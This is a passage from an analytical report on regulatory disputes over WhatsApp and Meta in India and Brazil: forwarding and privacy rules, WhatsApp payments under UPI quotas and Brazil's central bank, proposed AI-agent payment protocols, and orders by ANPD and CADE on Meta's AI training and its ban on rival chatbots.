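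On 23 February the companies made a narrower offer, dropping their request to suspend the tribunal's directions and promising to comply with those directions, which allow sharing with consent. The court accepted this, left every issue in the main appeals open and told Meta to file an affidavit with the Commission, as ThePrint reported. The court does not seem to have decided the appeals since, and it is unclear how WhatsApp has worded the choice it must now give Indian users.

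### Cost and other explanations

The simplest explanation for the difference is money. In 2020 WhatsApp earned 383 million rupees in India, all of it from businesses that paid to send messages, while Meta's display advertising there earned 79 billion. Forwarding between friends brought in nothing directly. Because free mass forwarding competes with paid mass messaging, a limit may even have suited the company, which launched its paid service for messaging customers at scale in August 2018, a month after the Indian cap. There is no evidence that this was a motive. The privacy terms, by contrast, supported the advertising business, which earned nearly all of the revenue.

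The companies' conduct in court mostly fits this account. They stopped contesting the opt-out in February 2026 but kept fighting the case in which the Commission wants its advertising ban restored. Meta's claim to the Commission that WhatsApp shared data for advertising only in limited scenarios fits less well, because if it was true, a ban would have cost little at the time. Meta was probably protecting future revenue, since it began showing advertisements inside WhatsApp in June 2025.

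WhatsApp sued in 2021 to stop the Commission's inquiry, when there was no fine or remedy to avoid, so cost does not explain the lawsuit. The type of demand may explain it better. In 2018 MeitY named a problem and left the solution to WhatsApp, which could choose its own forwarding limit, call it a test and take credit for the result. The Commission's inquiry could end in a formal finding that WhatsApp had broken the law, which regulators and claimants elsewhere could cite. A company has reason to fight such a finding even when the remedy is cheap.

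The forwarding cap may also have spread because other countries had the same problem. Recode's headline in July 2018 also mentioned violence in Myanmar, and misinformation on WhatsApp was a major issue in Brazil's election that October. WhatsApp might have adopted some worldwide limit without MeitY. India's influence is clearest in the timing of the cap and the choice of five as the limit.

The two disputes also differ less than they first appear to. In 2018 WhatsApp refused what the ministry most wanted, a way to trace messages, because it would have damaged the encryption on which the app's reputation rests. In 2021 it backed down from its threat to cut people off, which was turning users against it, and within weeks it extended that concession to other countries. The amount of revenue or trust WhatsApp would lose by making a concession therefore predicts its behaviour better than which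 dispute the concession belongs to. If that is right, WhatsApp will probably offer the new data-sharing choice only in India, because extending it to other countries would reduce the data Meta receives, even though it would take little engineering.

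## WhatsApp payments in India and Brazil

In the disputes over forwarding and privacy, Indian authorities had to put pressure on WhatsApp or defeat it in court. Payments were easier for regulators to control, because an app that moves money has to connect to banks and payment networks that the central bank supervises, and an authority can block the app by refusing the connection. WhatsApp began testing payments in India in February 2018 but could not offer them to everyone there until December 31, 2024. In Brazil it launched payments in June 2020, and the central bank stopped them eight days later.

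Neither dispute involved AI, but India's payment authorities are now deciding the terms on which an AI assistant may spend its user's money, and they control this in much the same way as they controlled WhatsApp payments.

### India's payment network

The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) lets people send money between bank accounts within seconds, using any of several competing apps. The apps hold no money. When a customer scans a shop's code and enters a PIN, the app sends the instruction through a partner bank to UPI's central system, which has the customer's bank debit one account and the shop's bank credit another. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a company owned by banks and supervised by the Reserve Bank, runs that central system.

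According to Prokerala's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026), UPI carried 86.7% of India's payments by number in the first half of 2026, but only 9.6% by value. Most UPI payments are small everyday purchases. Prepaid wallets and cards, the obvious alternative for a technology company that NPCI refused access to UPI, carried 3.5%.

No app can send a UPI payment until NPCI admits it, and NPCI can attach conditions by circular. This is the closest any Indian authority comes to pre-launch approval, and it doesn't depend on threats to block an app or remove its safe harbour.

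### The trial and the data rule

WhatsApp's payments trial in India in February 2018 was open to about a million people and ran through one bank. On 6 April, the Reserve Bank of India gave payment companies six months to start storing the full details of the payments they handled only on systems in India. Companies could also keep data abroad for the foreign part of an international payment.

WhatsApp said in October 2018 that it had built a local system. By then, a campaign group had challenged WhatsApp's compliance in the Supreme Court, and in 2019 the Reserve Bank told the court that WhatsApp still did not fully comply. The authorities did not accept that it complied until 2020. NPCI let WhatsApp go live on 5 November that year, 33 months after the trial began.

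The data rule was not a pretext invented for WhatsApp, since it covered every payment company and the Reserve Bank later enforced it against others. In 2021 the bank barred American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from taking on new Indian card customers until they complied.

India's data-localization rule set WhatsApp back more than its rivals because WhatsApp's payment service was still in a trial. Google's payment app had been on UPI since September 2017, and PhonePe, now the largest app, had started even earlier. Both could keep signing up customers while they moved their data, but WhatsApp had to comply before it could expand. UPI grew from about 171 million transactions in February 2018 to 2.2 billion in November 2020, and most people who joined in that period chose an app that was already open to them.

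### The cap on WhatsApp's users

NPCI's approval limited the service to 20 million users, when WhatsApp had about 400 million in India. Companies often choose to phase their own rollouts, but here NPCI imposed the stages and decided when each one ended. It doubled the limit to 40 million in November 2021. It then approved another 60 million users on 13 April 2022, according to NPCI (2022), raising the limit to 100 million. The limit stayed there for more than two and a half years, until NPCI's *WhatsApp Pay Can Now Extend UPI Services To All Users in India* (2024) announced its removal on 31 December 2024.

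Neither announcement includes the reasons for the size of the steps or the conditions WhatsApp had to meet to reach the next one. NPCI may have been watching for fraud or technical failures, but it published no figures on either, so outsiders can't tell whether the slow pace was justified.

Monthly transaction figures in Outlook Money's *WhatsApp Pay UPI Value More Than Doubles From Last Year* (2026) make it doubtful that the cap was holding WhatsApp back by the end.

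| Month | WhatsApp's UPI transactions | User limit at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2022 | 6.18 million | 100 million |
| July 2023 | 17.84 million | 100 million |
| July 2024 | 41.39 million | 100 million |
| July 2025 | 74.60 million | None |
| July 2026 | 167.89 million | None |

In July 2024, the number of payments WhatsApp handled was less than half the number of users it was allowed. Either it had not reached its user limit, or the people who had signed up rarely used it to pay. Raising the limit would not have fixed either problem quickly.

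After the cap ended, WhatsApp's monthly volume grew by only about 17% between December 2024 and June 2025, according to Outlook Business' *WhatsApp Pay Sees Muted 17% Rise in UPI Volumes Post Cap Removal* (2025). Growth then picked up, and volume more than doubled in the year to July 2026. WhatsApp still handled about 0.7% of UPI's 23.66 billion transactions that month, which put it eighth. PhonePe handled 10.86 billion and Google Pay 7.65 billion.

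The cap may still have hurt WhatsApp's payments service earlier. A company has little reason to advertise a service it may have to refuse to the next customer, and by the time WhatsApp could sign up everyone, Indians had settled payment habits. The lack of revenue probably also mattered. India has barred fees on ordinary UPI payments since 2020, so Meta would have spent money on rebates and advertising to win customers who brought in no direct revenue.

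### The 30% limit on any one app

On the day it approved WhatsApp, NPCI also announced that no outside app may handle more than 30% of UPI transactions, measured over a rolling three-month period. The limit was meant to prevent a failure at one company from stopping a large part of the country's payments, and perhaps also to keep WhatsApp, with its enormous user base, from taking over the network.

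Apps already above the limit had until the end of 2022. NPCI extended that by two years in December 2022 and by two more in December 2024. Upadhyay reported in *NPCI lifts limit for WhatsApp Pay, extends UPI cap by 2 years* that NPCI granted the second extension on the same day it lifted WhatsApp's user cap. The deadline is now 31 December 2026. People who spoke to a reporter for Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (2026) said NPCI will probably extend it again, though probably by less than two years. NPCI had not decided as of 30 November.

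In October 2026 two apps were over the 30% limit, PhonePe with 45.1% of transactions and Google Pay with 31.9%. Both shares have fallen since October 2024, when they were 47.7% and 37.4%. If those trends continued, Google Pay would drop below 30% during 2027, but PhonePe would take more than eleven years.

Enforcement would also be slow. An app at the limit would have to stop signing up new users, but its existing customers could keep paying as before. Prokerala's *UPI transactions surge 16 pc to Rs 31.53 lakh crore in October* (2026) reported that UPI's transactions rose 23% in the year to October 2026. At that rate, PhonePe's share would take about two years to fall to 30% even if its own volume stopped growing. It would take longer in practice, because existing customers keep finding more things to pay for.

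The people who spoke to Business Standard linked the delay to a fee on some merchants, such as railways, telecom companies and insurers. NPCI planned to bring the fee back on 15 October 2026, then postponed it until after Diwali without setting a new date. The fee was supposed to give smaller apps money to spend on winning customers. But if apps earn fees in proportion to the payments they handle, PhonePe would collect nearly half of the money and could outspend every other app.

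PhonePe disputes that there is a problem. Sameer Nigam, its chief executive, said in October that UPI has 450 million users and another 600 million people are still available to competitors. Rahul Chari, its co-founder, called the systemic risk "a solved engineering problem" because customers can switch apps freely. That is a fair point about a one-day outage, provided customers have a second app set up, but it is a weaker answer to the risk that the company handling 45% of payments gets into financial trouble or starts setting terms for merchants.

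NPCI might also raise the limit. A source told the paper that even with a 40% limit, PhonePe would not want to give up the five points above it.

NPCI held WhatsApp, a newcomer, to its user quota for four years but never enforced the 30% limit on the two market leaders. As with usernames, it was easier to hold something back than to take it away. The quota affected people who had not yet received WhatsApp's service and mostly had another app. Enforcing the 30% limit would have meant turning people away from the app most Indians would choose.

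### Eight days in Brazil

On 15 June 2020 WhatsApp launched payments across Brazil, the first country to get the service nationwide. People could link a debit or credit card, send money to each other for free and pay small businesses, which paid a 3.99% fee. The money moved over the Visa and Mastercard networks. The Brazilian institutions Banco do Brasil, Nubank and Sicredi supplied the first cards, and Cielo, Brazil's largest card processor, handled the payments.

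WhatsApp had not sought its own authorisation, apparently because it believed it was adding an interface to card networks that the central bank already supervised. The central bank disagreed, and on 23 June it ordered Visa and Mastercard to suspend payments through WhatsApp or face fines. The bank said a service that started without its prior analysis could irreparably damage competition, efficiency and data privacy in the payment system.

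Brazil's central bank addressed its order to Visa and Mastercard, which avoided any argument about whether it had authority over a messaging app. The two networks needed its authorisation for all their business in Brazil, so they had a strong reason to obey, and WhatsApp's payments could not work without them.

On the same day, CADE issued an interim order suspending the partnership between Facebook and Cielo, with a daily fine of R$500,000. WhatsApp had more than 120 million Brazilian users at the time, and CADE was concerned about the effect on other card processors if Cielo, the largest, had privileged access to those users. It lifted the order a week later, after the companies explained that the deal was not exclusive. From 30 June, only the central bank was still blocking the service.

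The bank then authorised transfers between individuals on 30 March 2021, and WhatsApp restarted them on 4 May. It authorised payments to businesses on 2 March 2023, and WhatsApp launched those on 11 April.

Between the suspension and the first approval, the central bank launched its own payment system, Pix, which opened to the public on 16 November 2020. Pix moves money between bank accounts in seconds at any hour and is free for individuals. The bank built Pix, runs it, writes its rules and supervises the companies that use it. Every institution with more than 500,000 active customer accounts had to offer it, so Pix appeared in nearly all Brazilian banking apps at once, five and a half months before anyone could send money through WhatsApp again.

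### Dates and delays

| Date | India | Brazil |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2018 | WhatsApp starts a trial with about a million users | |
| 6 April 2018 | Reserve Bank orders companies to store payment data only in India | |
| 15 June 2020 | | WhatsApp launches payments nationwide |
| 23 June 2020 | | Central bank and CADE suspend the service |
| 30 June 2020 | | CADE lifts its order |
| 5 November 2020 | NPCI approves WhatsApp for 20 million users and announces the 30% limit | |
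| 16 November 2020 | | Pix opens to the public |
| 30 March 2021 | | Central bank authorises transfers between people |
| 4 May 2021 | | Transfers restart |
| November 2021 | User limit rises to 40 million | |
| 13 April 2022 | User limit rises to 100 million | |
| 2 March 2023 | | Central bank authorises payments to businesses |
| 11 April 2023 | | Payments to businesses restart |
| 31 December 2024 | NPCI ends the user limit and moves the 30% deadline to the end of 2026 | |

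WhatsApp waited two years and nine months for approval in India and then spent just under four years and two months under a user limit. In Brazil, its transfers were unavailable for 315 days, and payments to businesses, the part that earned money, were unavailable for nearly two years and ten months.

The regulators did not cause all of the delays. In India, WhatsApp spent part of the delay meeting the data rule, and in Brazil it needed about five weeks after each approval to turn the service on.

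### Whether delay protected domestic systems

The charge of protectionism is strongest in Brazil. The central bank suspended WhatsApp payments when it was about to launch a competitor, Pix, and this conflict of interest would have made it a less impartial regulator than most even with the best intentions. The US included Pix among its complaints in a trade investigation it opened in 2025.

However, the central bank had announced Pix's name and November launch in February 2020, four months before WhatsApp launched payments in Brazil, so it did not create Pix in response to WhatsApp. The suspension also hurt Brazilian companies. State-controlled Banco do Brasil was one of Cielo's main owners, so a government that wanted to help its own firms would have had reasons to leave the service running.

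The central bank's competition argument was reasonable in principle. A messaging app that nearly everyone already has could become the place where people pay, and if others could not join its payment system, it would be hard to dislodge. But CADE, the competition regulator, was satisfied within a week on the one contract it examined. The central bank's concern was broader because it wanted different payment services to work with one another, which it meant to achieve through Pix. The policy reason and the protective effect are therefore difficult to separate, since a bank that believed in an open public system would have done much the same as one that wanted to protect its product.

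Privacy was also a plausible reason, because Brazil's data-protection law did not take effect until September 2020 and no data regulator could yet examine the launch. But privacy doesn't obviously explain why payments to businesses had to wait nearly three years.

Fraud is the weakest justification for treating Pix and WhatsApp payments differently. Criminals exploited Pix, in some cases by kidnapping people and forcing them to transfer money, and in October 2021 the central bank had to limit night-time transfers to R$1,000. The bank handled these risks by adjusting Pix while it was running, an opportunity WhatsApp did not get.

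The delay probably mattered most for shops. WhatsApp had announced a merchant fee of 3.99% of a sale. By the time it could offer shops payments in 2023, Pix cost them an average of about 0.2%, according to a 2022 estimate by the Bank for International Settlements. Even without a suspension, WhatsApp would have had to cut its fee or lose most of these merchants. In 2024 Meta announced that businesses could take Pix payments inside WhatsApp.

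The charge of protectionism needs restating for India, because WhatsApp ran on the domestic payment system, UPI, rather than competing with it. More WhatsApp payments would have meant more UPI payments, so a protective policy could have helped only rival apps. The main beneficiaries were two American-controlled apps, Walmart's PhonePe and Google Pay, which together had 77% of UPI transactions in October 2026.

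Paytm, the leading Indian-owned payment app in 2018, had complained loudly about WhatsApp's trial. The authorities do not seem to have been protecting Paytm, since in 2024 the Reserve Bank shut down most of the business of Paytm's banking affiliate for rule violations. Paytm had about 8% of UPI transactions in July 2026.

Politicians have also criticized the authorities for being too lenient. In September 2026, Randeep Surjewala of the opposition Congress party said the government should have charged the dominant foreign companies an annual fee for using UPI, according to Business Today's *UPI MDR* (2026).

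NPCI's recent conduct is better evidence of favouritism. Outlook Business (2026) reported in June that NPCI has invested in its own app, BHIM, whose share grew fivefold in two years to 1%. BHIM now has a larger share than WhatsApp, and NPCI sets the rules for both. NPCI also plans to let smaller apps launch some features early or exclusively. This need not hurt foreign companies, since WhatsApp is itself a small app on UPI and might qualify.

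The data rule and the worry about concentration explain India's actions better than protectionism does, at least up to 2022. These stated reasons are least convincing for the final period, when WhatsApp was limited to 100 million users and had under 1% of transactions. By then its data was in India, and its share was too small for NPCI to fear concentration.

### AI assistants that pay

In October 2025 NPCI, OpenAI and Razorpay, an Indian payments company, began a pilot that let people buy things through ChatGPT and pay by UPI. The online grocer BigBasket was among the first sellers. NPCI was also piloting a wider framework for payments by AI agents, according to Inc42's *UPI Transactions Touch All-Time High Mark At 20.7 Bn In October* (2025).

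Customers must enter a PIN for every ordinary UPI payment. An assistant that has to stop for the PIN is of little use for shopping, so the pilot used two features that let customers give permission in advance.

- UPI Circle lets an account holder delegate payments to someone else, who can be an AI agent.
- Reserve Pay lets a customer set aside a sum in the bank, which a seller can then draw on in several payments.

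With Reserve Pay, the customer enters a PIN once to block a sum of money. The assistant can later place an order and have the seller paid from that sum without asking again. Banks currently limit a block to about $105 for up to 90 days (Apetrei, 2026, *India prepares agentic AI payments on UPI*). UPI's average payment in early 2026 was 1,297 rupees, so a block at the limit covers seven or eight average payments.

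This limit on the blocked sum makes more sense as protection against fraud than the cap on WhatsApp's users did. Capping users reduces how many people a faulty service can harm, but not how much each of them can lose. The newer limit restricts how much an assistant can waste or a criminal can steal through the assistant, and the authorities can still let everyone use it.

In June 2026 Pine Labs, another Indian payments firm, went further by launching a protocol that lets an agent choose a product, negotiate and pay after the customer has authorised it once. ANI's *Pine Labs’ AI Agentic Payment Protocol for UPI* (2026) reported that its first live user was Gullak, a digital gold platform whose customers can set an agent to buy when the price reaches a target. The protocol extends UPI's system of advance mandates, which people already use for subscriptions and bills. Letting an agent decide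 when to buy gold is very different from scheduling a monthly electricity payment, although the payment network may handle both in much the same way.

#### The protocol that NPCI withdrew

NPCI meant to set common terms with a Unified Agentic Protocol, which some reports call the Unified Agent Protocol. On 1 September, Reuters described a plan to let AI agents make small payments without approval for each one, in a story Deccan Chronicle carried as *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026). Groceries were a likely first use. Kanchwala's *India May Soon Let AI Agents Make UPI Payments Without Manual Approval* lists spending limits, identity checks and audit trails among the proposed safeguards.

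The launch was due on Thursday 10 September at a financial technology conference in Mumbai, but late on Wednesday NPCI told the industry that it was off. The protocol lacked the clearance it needed from the Reserve Bank, according to five people cited in Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026). NPCI was expected to work on the concerns for a few months and apply again. No launch seems to have followed by early December.

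The concerns were user protection, liability when an agent misbehaves, and governance. Liability is the hardest of these. Existing rules treat a payment as either authorised by the customer or not. If someone tells an assistant to buy rice, it might buy ten times too much, within the limit and with valid credentials. The bank's records would show a properly authorised payment and the seller would have delivered what was ordered, but the customer never wanted it. The loss could fall on the customer, the AI company, the payment firm or the seller, and India has no rule for deciding which.

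An agent tricked by a scammer raises the same problem with worse consequences. One of Business Standard's sources said the industry needs enforceable guidelines because the current ones assume a human user.

The Reserve Bank has not published its reasons. On 11 September, Deputy Governor Shirish Chandra Murmu said that trust, customer protection and accountability must now be central to digital finance, according to IANS's *India’s fintech growth must be matched by resilience and accountability* (2026). In November the bank proposed approval by a "trusted person" for some online transfers, though it dropped an earlier idea of a compulsory one-hour wait, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026). It would be odd for the bank to add a second person's approval to some payments while letting software make others unsupervised, unless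 the amounts were small.

This delay suggests that India's payment policy is not purely protectionist, because the Reserve Bank held back a domestic product. NPCI's protocol would have competed with standards from Google, Visa and Mastercard, and one of the paper's sources said that "India needs its own protocol for payments". Payment companies had already launched agent frameworks in the United States, Europe, Singapore and Australia, according to Reuters. A central bank that cared mainly about establishing the national standard first would have let NPCI launch its protocol.

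#### The rules in late 2026

India has no rules in force specifically for AI agents that make payments, so agents must follow the general payment rules. Since April 2026, the Reserve Bank has required at least two forms of authentication for digital payments, with exceptions that include recurring payments the customer approved in advance. An agent can pay without fresh authentication only under an advance mandate, a delegation or a blocked sum, within the applicable limits.

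NPCI's hold did not by itself ban the services built on those features, and there are no reports that NPCI ordered Pine Labs to stop. Companies lack a common way to register an agent and prove that it may act for a particular customer. Without one, each company needs its own arrangements with banks and sellers, which is workable for a pilot but awkward for a service with 100 million users.

In November, OpenAI's India head promised UPI announcements, which suggests that the 2025 pilot had not yet become a general service. OpenAI can release a new model in India without anyone's consent, but for payments it has to wait for NPCI and the Reserve Bank, as WhatsApp did. Unlike WhatsApp, it also faces the risk that competitors will shape the liability rules before the authorities write them. WhatsApp's experience suggests that being in the trial gives little advantage if rivals with looser limits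 sign up the customers first.

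## Brazil's orders on Meta's AI, 2024 and 2026

Meta did not need anyone's approval to offer AI in Brazil, although it had needed the central bank's approval to offer payments through WhatsApp. Two regulators still restrained its AI business with interim orders. In July 2024 the data-protection authority, ANPD, ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data, and Meta responded by turning off its generative AI tools in the country. In January 2026 the competition authority, CADE, suspended new WhatsApp terms that would have barred rival AI assistants from the app.

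The first dispute left Brazilians with fewer AI tools for a time, whereas in the second, CADE acted to keep more of them available.

### Training on public posts

Generative AI models learn from large amounts of text and images, and Facebook and Instagram hold a great deal of both. On 26 June 2024, Meta updated its privacy policy to cover training these models on personal data, according to AFP's *Brazil orders Meta to stop using user data to train AI* (2024). Meta said it would use public posts but not private messages.

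ANPD opened an inspection on its own initiative because it saw signs that Meta's privacy policy broke Brazil's data-protection law, and it issued its order on 2 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*. The order came six days after the policy update. Regulators can rarely move that fast, and ANPD could partly because Meta had put its plan in writing.

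The order suspended the policy's provisions on AI training. It also required Meta to stop using personal data for that purpose in all its products, including data about people without accounts, as the law firm Campos Thomaz (2024) explained. Such people can still appear in a friend's public photographs.

ANPD's most basic objection was to Meta's legal basis. Brazilian law requires a company to have a recognised reason for using personal data, such as the person's consent. Meta relied on "legitimate interest", which allows a company to use data without consent, provided that people could reasonably expect the use and it does not override their rights. According to Candid.Technology's *Brazil suspends Meta’s policy to train AI on user data*, ANPD reasoned that users generally post for friends, relatives or a particular community, and would not have foreseen that something they shared years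 ago would train a new technology. The law also rules out legitimate interest as a basis for using sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or politics, which public posts often contain.

According to the law blog Lawrope, ANPD's other grounds were that Meta had not explained clearly what it was doing, that its privacy controls were hard to use, and that it was collecting data from children and teenagers without the protections they need. Shortly before the order, Human Rights Watch had reported finding photographs of Brazilian children in a dataset that developers use to train image generators. The dataset was not Meta's, but the finding made the danger to children easier to picture.

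Meta called the decision "a setback". Ronaldo Lemos, of a think-tank in Rio de Janeiro, said in a report by AP (2024) that Meta had been punished for being the only large technology company to announce its plans clearly and in advance, and that other companies would very likely respond by disclosing less. Acting on announcements, as MeitY also did with WhatsApp usernames, does have this drawback. However, Brazilian law requires companies to tell people how their data is used, so training in secret would be a breach that is harder to excuse. The deterrent depends on ANPD being able to detect secret training, and there is little sign that it can.

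### The withdrawal of Meta's AI tools

Meta asked ANPD to reconsider. On 10 July the authority refused but gave the company more time to prove that it had complied, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Upheld preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*. About a week later Meta suspended its generative AI tools in Brazil while it held talks with ANPD, according to a Reuters report repeated in the newsletter Technews Exclusive's *Meta Halts AI Use in Brazil Following Data Protection Authority's Ban*.

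ANPD had told Meta to stop training on Brazilians' data but had not asked it to withdraw its AI tools. Meta could have kept offering tools trained on other people's data. Perhaps its lawyers worried that what Brazilians typed into the tools might end up in training data and breach the order. Meta may also have wanted Brazilians to see what they were losing because of the dispute. The company said only that it was addressing ANPD's concerns, so its motive is unclear.

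The daily fine of R$50,000, which AP put at $8,820, is a poor explanation for Meta's compliance, since a full year of defiance would have cost the company about $3.2 million. ANPD's other powers posed a larger risk. At the end of a case, it can fine a company up to R$50 million per infringement, and it can prohibit the company from processing personal data at all, which would stop Meta's advertising business in Brazil. ANPD was very unlikely to go that far, but Meta had little reason to fight hard over a training set it could add to later.

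ANPD lifted the order on 30 August, 59 days after issuing it, because it had approved Meta's compliance plan. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, the plan required Meta to notify Facebook and Instagram users in clear language about AI training, make its privacy notice more precise, and tell people about their right to object. Meta also promised not to train on data from the accounts of people under 18 until ANPD reached a final decision.

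Meta AI launched in Brazil on 9 October 2024, eleven weeks after Meta opened it to users in Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico and Peru on 23 July. Meta added Portuguese support in the July launch.

ANPD's order probably had less effect than that. In July Meta had also added German and Italian without offering the assistant in Germany or Italy, so the addition of Portuguese doesn't show that Brazil was next. Bolivia and Paraguay, where no regulator is known to have objected, got Meta AI on the same October day as Brazil. But Brazil is one of WhatsApp's largest markets, and Meta would not normally make it wait as long as Paraguay. The order therefore seems to have delayed the launch by some weeks, even though ANPD never mentioned the assistant.

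### What users gained

Before the order, Brazilians who wanted to keep their posts out of Meta's AI training had to find out about the policy themselves and then work through settings that ANPD considered too complicated. Afterwards, Meta had to notify users and offer a simpler form for objecting, which people without accounts could also use.

Meta may still train on an adult's public posts unless that person objects, the same weakness as in India's opt-out from WhatsApp data sharing. Non-users are worse off, because Meta's notifications go to people with accounts. Someone who appears only in other people's photographs can object but is unlikely to hear about the training. Meta's promise about children has a similar gap, since it covered accounts that belong to minors, while many pictures of children are on their parents' accounts.

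ANPD also left its main legal objection unsettled. Once Meta improved its notices, the authority let training resume without consent, although in July it had doubted, among other things, whether people could expect this use at all. A notice sent in September 2024 can't change what people expected when they posted in 2012, though it may change what they expect of later posts. ANPD would have to address that point in a final decision, which it does not seem to have issued. The plan did not require Meta to withdraw or retrain any existing model, and it applied only to Meta.

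At the Irish data regulator's request, Meta paused its plan to train on Europeans' posts in June 2024. It went ahead in May 2025 after sending notices and offering an objection form. European regulators delayed the training for about eleven months, compared with two for ANPD, but the result was much the same because neither required Meta to ask users for permission first.

### WhatsApp's ban on rival assistants

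The 2026 case arose from a change WhatsApp made in October 2025 to the terms of its business service, which gives companies a software interface (API) for exchanging messages with their customers. The new terms barred AI companies from using the API when AI was the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality" on offer, and let Meta decide what counted as primary. An airline could still use AI to answer questions about its flights, but the terms no longer allowed general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, which people could message on WhatsApp like any other contact. The ban applied to new AI companies from 15 October 2025 and to existing ones from 15 January 2026.

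The ban did not apply to Meta AI. OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would leave WhatsApp in January, and said more than 50 million people had been using it there.

In the same passage, Meta told businesses not to let anyone use their WhatsApp data to train AI models, except to adapt a model for the business's exclusive use. This is reasonable, since customers' messages are more sensitive than public posts. Still, Meta was protecting data on its own service from other companies' AI only a year after it had argued with ANPD about its freedom to train on Brazilians' posts.

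Luzia and Zapia, the two companies that complained to CADE, offer assistants that manage calendars, transcribe conversations and make bookings. According to CADE commissioner Gomes, they said that most of their Brazilian users reached them through WhatsApp. They also accused Meta of "embrace, extend, extinguish", a strategy that became famous in the American case against Microsoft. They said Meta first invited AI developers onto its platforms, then launched its own assistant, then threw the others out.

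Meta's defence began with how it charges for the API. Businesses pay for marketing messages, practical notices such as payment reminders, and login codes, but customer service replies are free for 24 hours after the customer's latest message. A chatbot only replies to messages, so all its traffic was free. Meta said this traffic had put unexpected strain on its systems and blamed it for three outages.

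Meta's complaint about free traffic was reasonable. The company had designed free replies for shops that would also buy other kinds of message, and an AI assistant might send thousands of long answers without buying anything. But this justifies charging AI companies or limiting their traffic much better than it justifies banning them. It also doesn't justify exempting Meta's own assistant, unless Meta AI puts no comparable load on the system.

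Gomes rejected each of Meta's arguments. Meta could hardly say it had never expected AI services on its platforms, since its chief executive had publicly encouraged outside developers to bring them there. Meta listed the three outages but gave no technical evidence that chatbots had caused them. It had also let existing chatbots stay until January, which made little sense if they were endangering the service.

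Gomes left open Meta's argument that WhatsApp was not essential because the chatbots also had their own apps, for which Meta submitted user numbers. He said that CADE could test this only by collecting data from the industry, and that it could lift the order if it turned out that people mostly used the separate apps. But he noted that Brazilian mobile operators often don't count WhatsApp traffic against a customer's data allowance, which weakens Meta's case. Someone on a cheap plan can then use an assistant inside WhatsApp without using up their allowance, but not the same assistant in its own app.

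### CADE's order and the courts

CADE's investigators had used an interim order against WhatsApp's payments partnership in 2020. On 12 January 2026, they told Meta to suspend the ban and not to introduce new terms that could have similar effects "even indirectly". Meta also had to notify the AI companies it had planned to exclude.

Meta complied at first. On 16 January it told CADE that it was revising the terms to let chatbots use the API, and it exempted users whose phone numbers start with +55, Brazil's country code. The exemption took little work because Meta had already made one for Italian numbers. Rival assistants still could not answer users in other countries, such as Argentina.

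Meanwhile Meta asked a federal court to suspend the order. Under CADE's rules, an appeal to its tribunal does not put an order on hold, and Meta argued that this made its appeal pointless because the order would have its effect before the appeal was heard. The court granted the suspension by 22 January, which allowed Meta to apply the ban in Brazil.

The judge revoked the suspension on 3 March, finding that it could harm competition and consumers' basic rights more than leaving the order in place, according to Araujo and Martins (2026) in *Boletim PFE/Cade*, a bulletin by CADE's legal office. She saw concrete signs that Meta's ban would give Meta AI an artificial monopoly inside WhatsApp. She also noted that the order did Meta no irreversible harm, because the company could reintroduce its terms if it won its appeal. According to Gomes, she said that courts should defer to CADE's specialist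 decisions.

When the tribunal upheld the order the next day, Gomes added that suspending Meta's terms again was not enough, because Meta had used the gap to apply them. Meta had five days to let the excluded chatbots return and work as they had in January. But CADE could not make them return, and a company that had already moved its users to its own app had little reason to trust WhatsApp again.

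### The fee

According to Digital Policy Alert, Meta then told CADE that from 11 March it would charge $0.0625 for each free-form message AI chatbots sent through the API, the same as for a marketing message.

The small price adds up quickly. A person who received 20 replies a day would cost the chatbot's maker $1.25 a day, or about $37 a month. That is more than the roughly $20 AI companies typically charge for a monthly subscription, and Luzia and Zapia were competing with an assistant that Meta gives away. The comparison with marketing also seems wrong, because companies send marketing messages to sell something, while a chatbot replies to someone who asked a question.

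*Meta's chatbot pricing solution fails Brazil CADE's test* (Baumert, 2026) reported that by early April CADE had made clear that it did not accept charging for access as compliance while the order was in force. Later that month its tribunal ruled unanimously that Meta had disobeyed the order. CADE explained that the original order had restored free access, so a charge materially changed the conditions and could shut rivals out as effectively as the ban. Competition lawyers call this a constructive refusal to deal, in which a company offers access, but at a price nobody can pay. *Analysis of the WhatsApp case before CADE* (2026), by the law firm Baptista, describes the case as old theories reworked for digital markets, which fits this part of it well.

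Meta argued that CADE had prohibited it only from excluding chatbots and had not addressed charging them, and that its fee was reasonable and in line with other platforms. The first argument fails because CADE's January order also forbade new terms that had similar effects, even indirectly. The second is harder to dismiss, because CADE has not decided that every fee would be unlawful. In March Gomes asked the investigators to study paid access as part of the main inquiry, so CADE might eventually allow a lower fee. Until the inquiry ends, Meta must carry its rivals' traffic free of charge.

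CADE kept the fine of R$250,000 a day in force until Meta proves full compliance, according to CADE's *Ata de Sessão de Julgamento* (2026). If the fine ran from 11 March, it would have reached about R$10.8 million by 23 April, when CADE announced the ruling. At five reais to the dollar, Meta's fee on 800,000 messages a day would cover the fine, and a few popular chatbots could easily send that many. The fine alone is therefore too small to make the fee unprofitable. In practice, most small rivals would leave rather than pay the fee, so Meta would gain their users but not the fee revenue.

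It is unclear what has happened since then. In the next issue of their bulletin, which covers events up to July 2026, Araujo and Martins still listed the judge's March ruling as the latest step in Meta's lawsuit. CADE does not seem to have finished its main inquiry by early December. Neither side seems to have said publicly whether Meta has dropped the fee in Brazil or how much of the fine it has paid.

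By 4 December the lower house of Congress had passed a bill on competition in digital markets (Magalhães, *PL das big techs*, 2026). It would give CADE powers to regulate and supervise large technology companies, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Governo Lula e relator querem aprovar regulação concorrencial das big techs* (2026). CADE could then set duties for these companies in advance, without waiting for a complaint like Luzia's. The Senate still has to vote. The government had wanted to pass it by the end of the year, because it expects a more right-wing Congress in 2027, and the United States opposes the bill.

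### Italy and the European Union

Italy's competition authority acted first, ordering Meta in December 2025 to suspend the ban, which explains the exception for Italian phone numbers. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened its own investigation the same month but did not issue an order until 9 June 2026.

| | Italy | Brazil | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
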